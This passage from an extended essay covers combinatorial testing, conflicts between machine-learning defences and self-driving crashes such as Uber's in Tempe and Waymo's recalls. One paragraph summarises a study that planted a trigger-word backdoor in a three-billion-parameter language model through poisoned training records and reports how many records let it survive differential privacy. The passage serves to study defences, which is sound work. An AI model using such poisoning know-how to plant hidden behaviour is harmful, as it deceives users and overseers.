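where t is the order of the combinations. Going from 10 features to 100 doubles the logarithm, so the formula suggests about twice as many tests, even though the number of triples grows more than a thousandfold. NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 features. Raising the order costs more. With six values per feature, v^t is 36 for pairs and 46,656 for six-way combinations.

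Classifying failures among 100 features by testing the baseline, each feature alone, every pair and every triple takes 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 tests. Searching with a covering array and running matched controls only for the combinations that fail takes fewer tests.

There is some evidence that the method works in practice. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, describe ten commercial projects in which one team chose its tests by hand and another used a tool to cover all pairs. The pairwise teams found 13% more defects in total and 2.4 times as many per hour. However, the man who ran the comparison later founded a company that sells such tools. According to NIST's 2016 bulletin, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin estimated savings of about 20% in testing costs from eight pilot projects. Results can vary within one system. In tests of the planning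 software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, cited by Kuhn and Reilly, covering all pairs found 88% of one class of bugs but only half of the bugs in the interface to the planning engine.

### What the guarantee assumes

A covering array guarantees that the tests include every combination of values for any group of parameters up to a chosen size. Whether the tests reveal every failure caused by such a combination depends on how the tester has described the system.

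To find a failure with combinatorial testing, the tester has to know the relevant features, and many failures in service depend on something outside the program. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) attributes about 70% of the failures it examined to faults that developers would have struggled to reveal in-house, and 78% of those faults needed some interaction with the environment, such as the operating system, a driver or the network. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (2016), Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found that bugs with such indirect causes tend to need more conditions to produce a failure. Combinatorial tests can find these bugs only if the indirect conditions are present during testing.

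Programmers have a way to notice that something is missing from the list. Let M be the proportion of t-way combinations that the tests contain, and B the smallest proportion of combinations that makes the program enter any of its branches. NIST states that the tests will reach every branch if

M + B > 1

For a branch that runs only when two on/off settings are both on, B is 0.25, so tests that cover more than 75% of the pairs must reach it. A full covering array has M = 1, so it should reach every branch that depends on t or fewer of the listed features. If some code never runs, the tester may have omitted a feature, chosen the wrong values or tested combinations of too few features. This may have happened with the train software, where even the four-way tests ran only 88% of the code on average.

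Each feature must also have only a few possible values. The ventilator's flow rate is continuous, so a tester has to divide it into ranges and try one value from each, assuming that the program treats all values in a range alike. Suppose the tester uses 4 litres per minute to represent the range from 0 to 5. The array will pair that value with altitude 0, and the test will pass, because the failure at that altitude occurs only when the flow rate is below 2.2. The combination of range and altitude will count as covered even though the test missed the failure.

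Finally, testers need a way to recognise wrong results, and a slightly wrong dose is harder to notice than a crash. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering all four-way combinations of 20 features with ten values each takes around 20,000 tests, which is too many to work out the correct answers by hand. Testers instead write checks that every result must satisfy, or calculate the expected results from a formal model of the system. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add that the method may work poorly when a failure depends on a sequence of events, because an ordinary covering array specifies which values occur together but not their order.

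All of these assumptions are weaker for learned models. A ventilator's settings can be listed, but nobody has a complete list of the properties of a photograph that might affect a classifier. The array's guarantee also depends on which features the tester chooses, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) notes for models that answer questions about images. Fog and brightness vary continuously, and a learned boundary need not fall at a round number or stay in the same place when another feature changes. Checking the model's answers often requires people to label the test images.

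The explanation for the interaction rule is also weaker for neural networks, because it relies on the simple conditions that programmers write, and a network that classifies an image typically computes its answer from all the pixels together. The limit of six found in browsers and medical devices is no reason to expect the same limit in such a network, so researchers have to study the model itself to learn how many features a prediction depends on. A single passed test is also less informative, because a lane detector might succeed on one foggy, blurred road and fail on the next, whereas a conventional program that handles a combination correctly will usually do so again.

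### Combination coverage of training and test data

Covering arrays are designs for new tests, but developers of learned models often start with data that somebody has already collected. They can measure its combination coverage, which is the proportion of valid t-way combinations that occur at least once. Kuhn works through an example with four tests of four on/off variables. The same numbers could describe four photographs:

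| Photograph | Fog | Blur | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every feature is present in at least one photograph and absent from at least one, so checking the features one at a time finds nothing missing. The features form six pairs with four possible settings each, which makes 24 combinations. The photographs contain 19 of these, a coverage of 79%. The missing combinations include fog with blur and fog at night. Three more photographs would cover all the missing combinations: one with fog, blur and rain, one with fog, night and rain, and one with only fog and night.

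Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech have applied this measure to machine learning. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, uses it to compare two datasets, for example to find combinations that occur where a model will operate but not in its training data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues used coverage on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to select test sets that were hard for the models, training sets that made the models more robust, and extra data for adapting a model to a new setting. MNIST is small and simple, so it is weak evidence about photographs of roads. Developers must also divide continuous features into a finite set of values to measure coverage, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage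 Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes, which brings back the problem of choosing the ranges.

Simple coverage counts a combination as present whether it occurs once or ten thousand times. That makes sense when testing ordinary software, where one occurrence can reveal a fault, but one training example may have almost no effect on a model. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) therefore extended the measure to count how often each combination occurs. The CLIP results described earlier also suggest that frequency matters, since accuracy was lower for pairs of objects that appeared together less often than expected by chance.

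A pilot study by the same group (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the relationship is less simple for other models. The researchers varied the imbalance among combinations in a public dataset and trained several classical machine learning algorithms on it. Greater imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard methods for ranking the importance of individual features did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. A developer therefore can't infer a model's performance from a coverage score or assume that a larger dataset will fix a gap. The study used one dataset and no large neural networks, so it is unknown how far its results extend.

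Image datasets can lack many combinations of class and visual concept. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) examines how often each class occurs with each concept in several datasets. In CUB, a collection of bird photographs, 53.9% of these pairs never occur in the training data. Across the datasets, lower coverage of the pairs was associated with weaker representations of the concept inside the model. Making the classes equally common did not fill most of these gaps, because repeating existing images adds no new combinations.

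The 53.9% needs careful interpretation, however, because many of those pairs may be missing only because the species never has the trait. The standard definition of coverage excludes impossible combinations, so someone who knows birds has to separate them from the ones that photographers failed to collect. An engineer can do this in an afternoon for a few ventilator settings, but a dataset with 100 yes/no features has 19,800 two-way combinations to check.

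## Telephone services and model defences that conflict

Telephone engineers used the word "feature" for an optional service such as call forwarding. They found that the hardest part of testing two features together could be deciding what the right result was, because each feature could have a clear specification even though nobody had specified what should happen to a call that involved both. They called this the feature interaction problem.

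Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) explain in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that the problem gained attention in the early 1990s, when telephone networks were adding many such services. Different companies made the equipment and ran the networks, and developers could no longer foresee every interaction even within a single device. The usual example is a call to a busy line. Call waiting alerts the subscriber to the call, while call forwarding sends it to another number, so a network that offers both must apply one or the other.

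### A blocked call that gets through

Suppose subscriber A blocks outgoing calls to C, and B forwards all incoming calls to C. When A dials B, the blocking service compares the dialled number with A's list, finds no match and lets the call through. The forwarding service then redirects the call to C.

| A dials B | B does not forward | B forwards to C |
|---|---|---|
| **A blocks nothing** | B's phone rings: right | C's phone rings: right |
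| **A blocks C** | B's phone rings: right | C's phone rings: wrong |

As in the Mercury-Redstone shutdown, no part broke. Each service met its specification, since one had to refuse calls that A dialled to C and the other had to send B's calls to C. The network does the same thing in both cells of the right-hand column, and blocking C changes only what it should do. A presumably wanted never to be connected to C, and the engineers used the dialled number as a proxy for that wish. The proxy fails when another service sends the call to a different number.

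One remedy is a rule that gives one service priority over the other. If blocking overrides forwarding, the network refuses the call, but then A can't reach B, which neither of them wanted. The rule also requires the network to compare A's list with the call's final destination. Either the equipment that forwards B's calls must have access to A's list, or A's equipment must receive the forwarding destination, and the two pieces of equipment may belong to different companies. Fifty services form 1,225 pairs that might need a rule, and a fifty-first service adds 50 more. The rules can also contradict one another. If X overrides Y, Y overrides Z and Z overrides X, every pair has a rule, but the rules don't determine which service takes priority in a call that involves all three.

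Engineers can look for conflicts before they release a service by writing the specifications in logic:

- Blocking: A is never connected to C.
- Forwarding: anyone who calls B is connected to C.

If A calls B, the second statement requires a connection that the first forbids, and a program can find this contradiction automatically. But if the engineers write the first statement as "refuse the call when A dials C", the program will find no contradiction. The method therefore works only if somebody has written down what the subscriber wants. It can also require a lot of computation, because the program may have to examine every joint state of the services. Ten services with five states each have up to 5^10 joint states, or about 9.8 million.

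Another option is run-time arbitration, in which a program in the network settles conflicts as they arise, including ones that nobody predicted. In the example, the blocking service has finished its work before forwarding begins, so the network would have to keep A's restriction attached to the call. The arbitrator also needs a default choice. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can pick the lowest of the speeds its components suggest. They also mention that Android asks the user when several apps could handle a request. A telephone call has no default as obviously safe as the lowest speed, and subscribers would tire of answering questions as services multiplied.

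### Why learned models are harder to compose

Kästner and colleagues argue that systems built from several learned models have a harder version of the same problem, because the models lack full specifications. They compare such systems with a tax program made of three parts. For any input, each part's output is either right or wrong. If the tax return is wrong, an engineer can find the part that caused the error. Fixing that part should not make the program less correct, though it may expose other faults.

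In 2017, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied an image-captioning system made of three models. The first detects objects in a picture, the second writes 500 sentences about them, and the third picks the best sentence. For one photograph, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model detected a blender that wasn't there, although with low confidence. The second wrote an implausible sentence about it, and the third picked that sentence. It is hard to say which model an engineer should improve first.

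Improving one model in a system can also make the system's output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the system's caption wrongly put the bear on top of a computer. When the researchers corrected the list of detected objects by hand, the new caption included a person who was not in the picture. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the corrected list gave more weight to the glasses, and that the second model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

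Developers usually judge a learned model by its accuracy on a sample, but the accuracies of the models in a system don't determine the accuracy of the system. Suppose three models in a row are each right on 95% of their test inputs, and any mistake spoils the result. The system is right 85% of the time if the mistakes never coincide and 95% if they always do. This range assumes that each model receives inputs like those in its own test, but in service the second model receives the first model's output, including its mistakes. Later models may learn to compensate for the common mistakes of earlier ones, which would make the system more accurate than the range suggests.

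Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast with ordinary software is one of degree. Most software specifications are also informal and incomplete. But engineers can usually write a missing specification when they need it, whereas people may disagree about whether a caption is correct.

Kästner and colleagues think that the methods developed for feature interactions still help. Integration tests can check properties that should hold whatever else is in the system. For example, a car should detect an obvious traffic light even after engineers add a filter against malicious inputs. Engineers can also find conflicts by analysing requirements, even without a full specification. A list of what each device in a house controls would show that the heater and the window opener both affect the temperature. For learned models, Kästner and colleagues put more hope in designing systems with isolated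 components and a deliberate method for combining their outputs. The captioning system's third model already does some of this combining, but it is also learned, so engineers can't easily inspect how it resolves conflicts between outputs. The paper supports its case with examples and does not measure how often learned components conflict.

### One defence and an unrelated risk

Defences for machine learning models are easier to study, because researchers can measure how well each one serves its purpose. An attacker can mislead an image classifier by making small changes to a picture. Adversarial training counters this by including such altered pictures in the training data. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) reports that adversarial training raised a model's accuracy on altered pictures of clothing from 8% to 77%, but lowered its accuracy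 on unaltered ones from 91% to 87%.

The same defence may increase other risks. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) warns that attackers may more easily discover whether a person's record was in the training data, and that the model may discriminate more between groups. The post attributes such side effects mainly to overfitting and memorisation. Adversarial training pushes the model to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training example. A model that fits its training examples this closely may respond differently to new ones, which an attacker can exploit. The survey by Duddu and colleagues links the fairness problem to unbalanced training data, in which some groups have few examples.

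These are not joint failures, since adversarial training by itself would fail a privacy or fairness test.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing a defence against a risk it was not designed for. The library does not yet support combining two defences that both act during training. In one experiment, an attacker tried to infer people's race and sex from the outputs of a model defended by adversarial training. On census records, the defence raised the attacker's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one strength of the defence but was only 68% at the highest strength. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller call the result inconclusive.

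Their clearest result concerns differential privacy, which caps the influence of each training record and adds noise. They tested whether it would also stop a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data and sets off with a trigger. They used a language model with three billion parameters and a short nonsense word as the trigger. With 67 poisoned records among 67,349, a strict privacy setting cut the attack's success from 99% to 2%. With 3,367 poisoned records, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. Limiting each record's influence does little when thousands of records train the model to behave the same way. Someone who tested only one of these amounts could have concluded either that the defence stops backdoors or that it has no effect on them.

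### Two defences that undo each other

Some owners protect their model with a backdoor that serves as a watermark. They add a small white patch to some of the training pictures and train the model to give a chosen answer to any picture with the patch. If a competitor's model gives the same answer to these pictures, it is probably a copy. This kind of watermark works well alone. In the clothing tests, the model gave the chosen answer on 99.9% of marked pictures. But adversarial training and differential privacy can both weaken backdoors, including those added by owners. In earlier experiments, Szyller and Asokan found that each conflicts with this kind of watermark.

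Duddu and colleagues turned this explanation into Def\Con, a procedure for predicting whether two defences will conflict without training a model. The user works through these steps:

1. If both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training), predict a conflict if the one applied second changes the whole model or all the training data. Otherwise predict none.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness, as a watermark relies on a backdoor. If it doesn't, predict no conflict.
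3. If it does, predict a conflict when the later defence protects against that weakness.

The first test of the procedure used eight combinations of defences from earlier studies, three of which conflicted. The procedure classified seven correctly. Its one error was to predict that differential privacy would erase a watermark. The watermark survived because its marked examples were similar enough to ordinary ones. A simpler rule, which treats defences as compatible whenever they act at different stages, was right about four. The eight cases are a weak test because earlier studies had been used to refine the procedure.

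They then trained models with 30 new combinations, using pictures of clothing and faces. A combination counted as effective if each defence still worked about as well as it did alone. According to Aalto SSG, Def\Con predicted 27 of the 30 correctly. Always predicting "no conflict" would also score well if most pairs were compatible, so the researchers averaged the success rates on conflicting and compatible pairs, which gave 86%. They did not test ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining such defences would require non-standard training or changes to the defences. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten.

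### Where the studies disagree

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) covers many more combinations. The researchers surveyed 35 defences, got 11 working together in one system, and used them to build more than 700 combinations, which they ran on a standard set of small photographs. They measured a defence's effect by comparing each combination that included it with the same combination without it. They counted a conflict if any measure of performance worsened by more than a threshold, and treated changes below 2% as negligible and those above 5% as severe.

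Of 15 pairs that earlier researchers had also considered, eight conflicted. One was adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes parts of a trained model to destroy backdoors. Def\Con had predicted no conflict for this pair, but Duddu and colleagues also found one in their own experiments. Def\Con probably got this wrong because it checks whether one defence overrides another only when both act at the same stage. Pruning comes after training and may remove what adversarial training added.

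Sharma and colleagues found conflicts in three pairs where Duddu and colleagues had reported none. Two of these pairs involve fingerprinting, which looks for traces of the owner's training data in a suspected copy. One pairs it with adversarial training and the other with differential privacy. Both were among the eight pairs that Duddu and colleagues took from earlier studies, so if the newer results replaced the older ones, Def\Con's score would fall from seven to five.

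Different criteria for success may explain part of this disagreement. Duddu and colleagues count a fingerprint as working if it passes a test of statistical significance, while Sharma and colleagues measure how confident the identification is. The identification could become less confident and still pass the first test. One of the conflicts also has independent support. Waheed and colleagues cite later work in which adversarial training defeated this type of fingerprint. Their group includes an author of Def\Con and an author of the earlier experiments.

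The third pair combines adversarial training with explanations, which estimate how much each part of a picture influenced the model's answer. In Duddu and colleagues' results, the effect depended heavily on the dataset. Adversarial training raised the explanation error from 0.12 to 0.22 for pictures of clothing but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.15 for faces.

Some of the conflicts in Landseer may be noise. Sharma and colleagues count a loss of just over 2% as a conflict, but when they tried to reproduce published results, they accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs. They also report that defences applied before or during training interfere in more than 95% of combinations, but they count improvements as well as losses as interference, so this figure is not a conflict rate.

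Landseer also found an effect that testing defences in pairs would miss. Before training, a developer can remove unusual examples from the data and add a watermark. The order makes no difference if these are the only two defences. If the developer also uses adversarial training or pruning, removing the unusual examples first gives better results. Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences pair by pair, so it could approve the worse order.

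## Driving software and unfamiliar combinations on the road

Uber faced a similar conflict when it tested self-driving software in Volvo cars, which came with their own emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Uber therefore had Volvo's system switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

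The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

### The Tempe crash

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. If the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and predicted they would stay where they were.

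| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
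| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

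The car slowed slightly before the alarm because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing in such places, but it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if the label stayed the same. A changing label could also be harmless. If the software briefly lost the history of a car driving along its lane, the car's usual goal would still give roughly the right path. In Tempe the software had neither a usable history nor the right goal, so it kept predicting that the woman would stand still or travel along the road.

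It is less clear how much the bicycle and the darkness mattered. The bicycle may have made the labels less stable, since the sensors picked up a person and a bicycle side by side. Radar and lidar don't need daylight, and the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the forward camera's video shows her only in the last two seconds, so darkness may still have deprived the software of useful images. Separating these effects would require running the original software on the same crossing in daylight and again without the bicycle. The NTSB does not report such tests.

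### Safeguards that relied on one another

Several of Uber's design choices had a sensible purpose, but each removed some protection and left more to the operator. Uber added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist, and it gave the operator time to take over. Switching off Volvo's braking avoided interference between the radars. In late 2017, Uber also cut the crew from two people per car to one, because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events and the change let the company run more cars.

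Other elements were defects in their own right. The software made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. It would not brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe. It also discarded an object's history when it changed the object's label, although a new label does not affect how a person is moving. The operator broke company rules by using her phone, and Uber rarely checked the video that would have revealed it.

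The operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, usually without harm. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road without consequence. The NTSB nevertheless named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

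A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how the delay and the braking limits combined. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Uber's software, however, limited braking to 0.71 g, restricted how quickly it could build up, and braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

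If Uber had removed only the delay, the software would still have calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, and would have slowed the car gently. If Uber had allowed full braking but kept the delay, the car would have braked hard for only 0.2 seconds and hit the woman at about 36 mph instead of 39. With both changes, the car could have almost stopped. Real brakes need a fraction of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. The two changes together would have achieved far more than the sum of their separate effects, which makes this an interaction failure.

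Volvo simulated how its own braking system would have responded to 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British group, recreated the scene on a closed track with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. These tests suggest that Volvo's system could have prevented the death, though neither included Uber's interfering radar.

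Uber later changed its radar frequency and set priorities between the two systems' braking commands so that both systems could stay on. It also removed the delay, kept each object's history when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because that version included several changes, the result does not show which were needed.

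### A towed pickup and a hidden officer

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona, a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and driving straight along a center turn lane, with the pickup sticking out at an angle into the next lane. The first Waymo approached from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and the second Waymo hit the pickup too. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

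Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned. Since the pickup was facing backwards, these would have been its front wheels, which can steer. They would have kept pushing it to one side, so it neither lined up with the tow truck nor followed in its tracks. The software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. The report does not specify the predicted motion, but an assumption that a towed vehicle soon swings back into line would explain the error.

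Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, with no mechanical repairs. It filed the recall in February, after discussions with NHTSA, and Waymo (2024) describes the recall as a way to inform the public of an update already under way. Waymo didn't explain in the filing how the new software predicts a towed vehicle's motion, so an outsider can't tell whether it handles only this arrangement or unusual towing in general. It also didn't report separate tests of a pickup towed backwards in a straight line and one towed at an angle but facing forwards. The evidence for Waymo's explanation that the combination caused the failure is therefore two collisions, without matched controls.

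The second collision shows how identical software can repeat a mistake across a fleet. Every Waymo with that software would tend to make the same prediction about the pickup, whereas one human driver's misjudgment would not make the next driver more likely to misjudge it. Because both collisions involved the same pickup, the second adds little evidence about how common such pickups are.

A later Waymo collision, on 8 May 2026, also depended on what the software did with earlier information. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an officer directing traffic signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a weak source for these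 details, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. By this account, the car no longer obeyed the order to stop once it lost sight of the officer.

Waymo said it had finished updating the software for this problem in November 2026. But an update does not always fix a problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) announced a fix for cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had switched off its warning lights or retracted its stop sign. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since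 March 2026.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this arrangement had worked in smaller outages, and during this one the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals.

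According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator, its cars met the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help.

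According to Waymo, the conditions were widespread dark signals, a rule that made cars wait for confirmation, and more requests than remote staff could answer promptly. This resembles the overloaded kitchen circuit. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and receive 90, cars rarely wait long. If they receive 110, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A trial with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem. Stopped cars also obstruct traffic, and Waymo says congestion caused some of the long stops, so delays may have grown faster than this calculation predicts.

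Accounts of the cause differ. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is compatible with Waymo's account, but it attributes the problem to the company's decision to keep so many cars running without enough support. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed. Poor connections could have delayed answers even with enough staff. Waymo's reply to the regulator does not mention the network failures or explain why requests rose at 5 pm. The sun set at about that time, so darkness may also have contributed.

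The consequences are better documented. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars. It also says that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which agrees with Waymo's statement that over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The authority reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline and that one responder waited 53 minutes.

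The surge in requests is a credible cause of at least some stops, since Waymo has described its timing and admitted that answers were slow. The share of stops it caused remains unverified. Waymo says not all 1,593 stops were at dark signals but gives no breakdown, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to reveal the ratio of remote workers to cars. It has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, which should reduce requests.

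### How developers search for such conditions

None of these cases required a part to break, so ISO 26262, the usual standard for faults in car electronics, would not cover them well. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate. In its terms, the weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it are a triggering condition. In Tempe, discarding an object's history was an insufficiency, and a person whose label kept changing as she crossed the road was a triggering condition.

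The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers first examine the design for known weaknesses and list conditions that might expose them. They then change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and test the known hazardous scenarios again. They also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving on public roads, studying accidents and generating random variations in simulation. They aim to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, since they can't prove that no unknown hazard remains.

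Scenario-based testing makes this search more systematic. A developer describes a situation in words, such as "a person pushes a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk", then chooses the quantities that can vary, such as walking speed, crossing angle, lighting and the car's speed, and gives each a range. With eight quantities of five values each, a covering array can include every pair of values in a few dozen scenarios instead of all 390,625. Developers can also measure how close the simulated car comes to a collision in each scenario and try new values near the worst results. This can find dangerous combinations between the values first chosen, but it can miss a small dangerous region if the surrounding results look safe.

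As with other software tests, the search misses any feature that nobody lists. If the list omits the angle of a towed vehicle, no combination of speeds and lighting will reproduce the Phoenix collisions. The simulator must also reproduce the relevant weakness. A simulation with perfect sensors, like Volvo's, would always label a pedestrian correctly, so it could not reveal Uber's problem with changing labels. To reproduce what happened in San Francisco, the test would have needed hundreds of cars sharing a limited number of remote workers, and the traffic those cars obstructed.

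Developers can also take test conditions from recalls. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Developers can turn that into a scenario and vary the car's speed, the depth of the water and the distance at which the car detects it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) suggests a harder scenario, in which cars might enter freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the zone, or both. A test with only a construction zone would miss the first cause, which requires another hazard nearby.

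### Why miles say little about rare pairs

Companies often cite the total distance their cars have driven as evidence of safety. That distance helps estimate their average crash rate, but it is much less useful for assessing rare combinations of conditions. Suppose one condition is present on 1% of miles and another on 0.1%. A fleet that drives 10 million miles covers 100,000 miles with the first and 10,000 with the second. If the conditions are independent, it covers only 100 miles with both. The same shortage of data makes it hard to measure errors for small groups of people, as discussed later.

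Handling an unfamiliar combination correctly once is weak evidence that the software will do so reliably. Suppose a certain kind of towed vehicle appears once in 5 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails in fewer than one in ten encounters, the company would need about 30 encounters without a failure, or about 150 million miles of driving. At the time of the Phoenix recall, KRTV reported Waymo's total as more than 10 million miles. Miles driven with older software may not count, because an update can change how the car responds.

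Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The route was 11.2 miles long, so the fleet had covered roughly 560,000 miles on it if the cars usually completed it. The city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day near the crash site, though a concert had probably raised the number. If one run in 10,000 met someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night, the whole record would contain five such encounters. Any that ended safely because the operator braked would not be evidence that the software could handle the situation.

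Mileage is even harder to interpret because some conditions don't occur independently. A power cut darkens many traffic signals at once, so many cars send requests to the same remote workers. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, including some in smaller outages where its confirmation system had worked. Meeting a thousand dark signals one at a time over several years would add to that mileage, but it wouldn't test what happens when hundreds of cars need confirmation on the same evening.

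## Face analysis errors at the intersection of groups

Developers who test face analysis systems also have too little data on rare pairs of features. In 2017, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) in IJB-A, a US government collection of test photographs, were darker-skinned women, so a system could get all of them wrong and still score above 95%. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection and used it to test three commercial products.

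### The Gender Shades audit

The products were gender classifiers, which label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries near the light and dark ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest grades "lighter" and the rest "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that each system misclassified.

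| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
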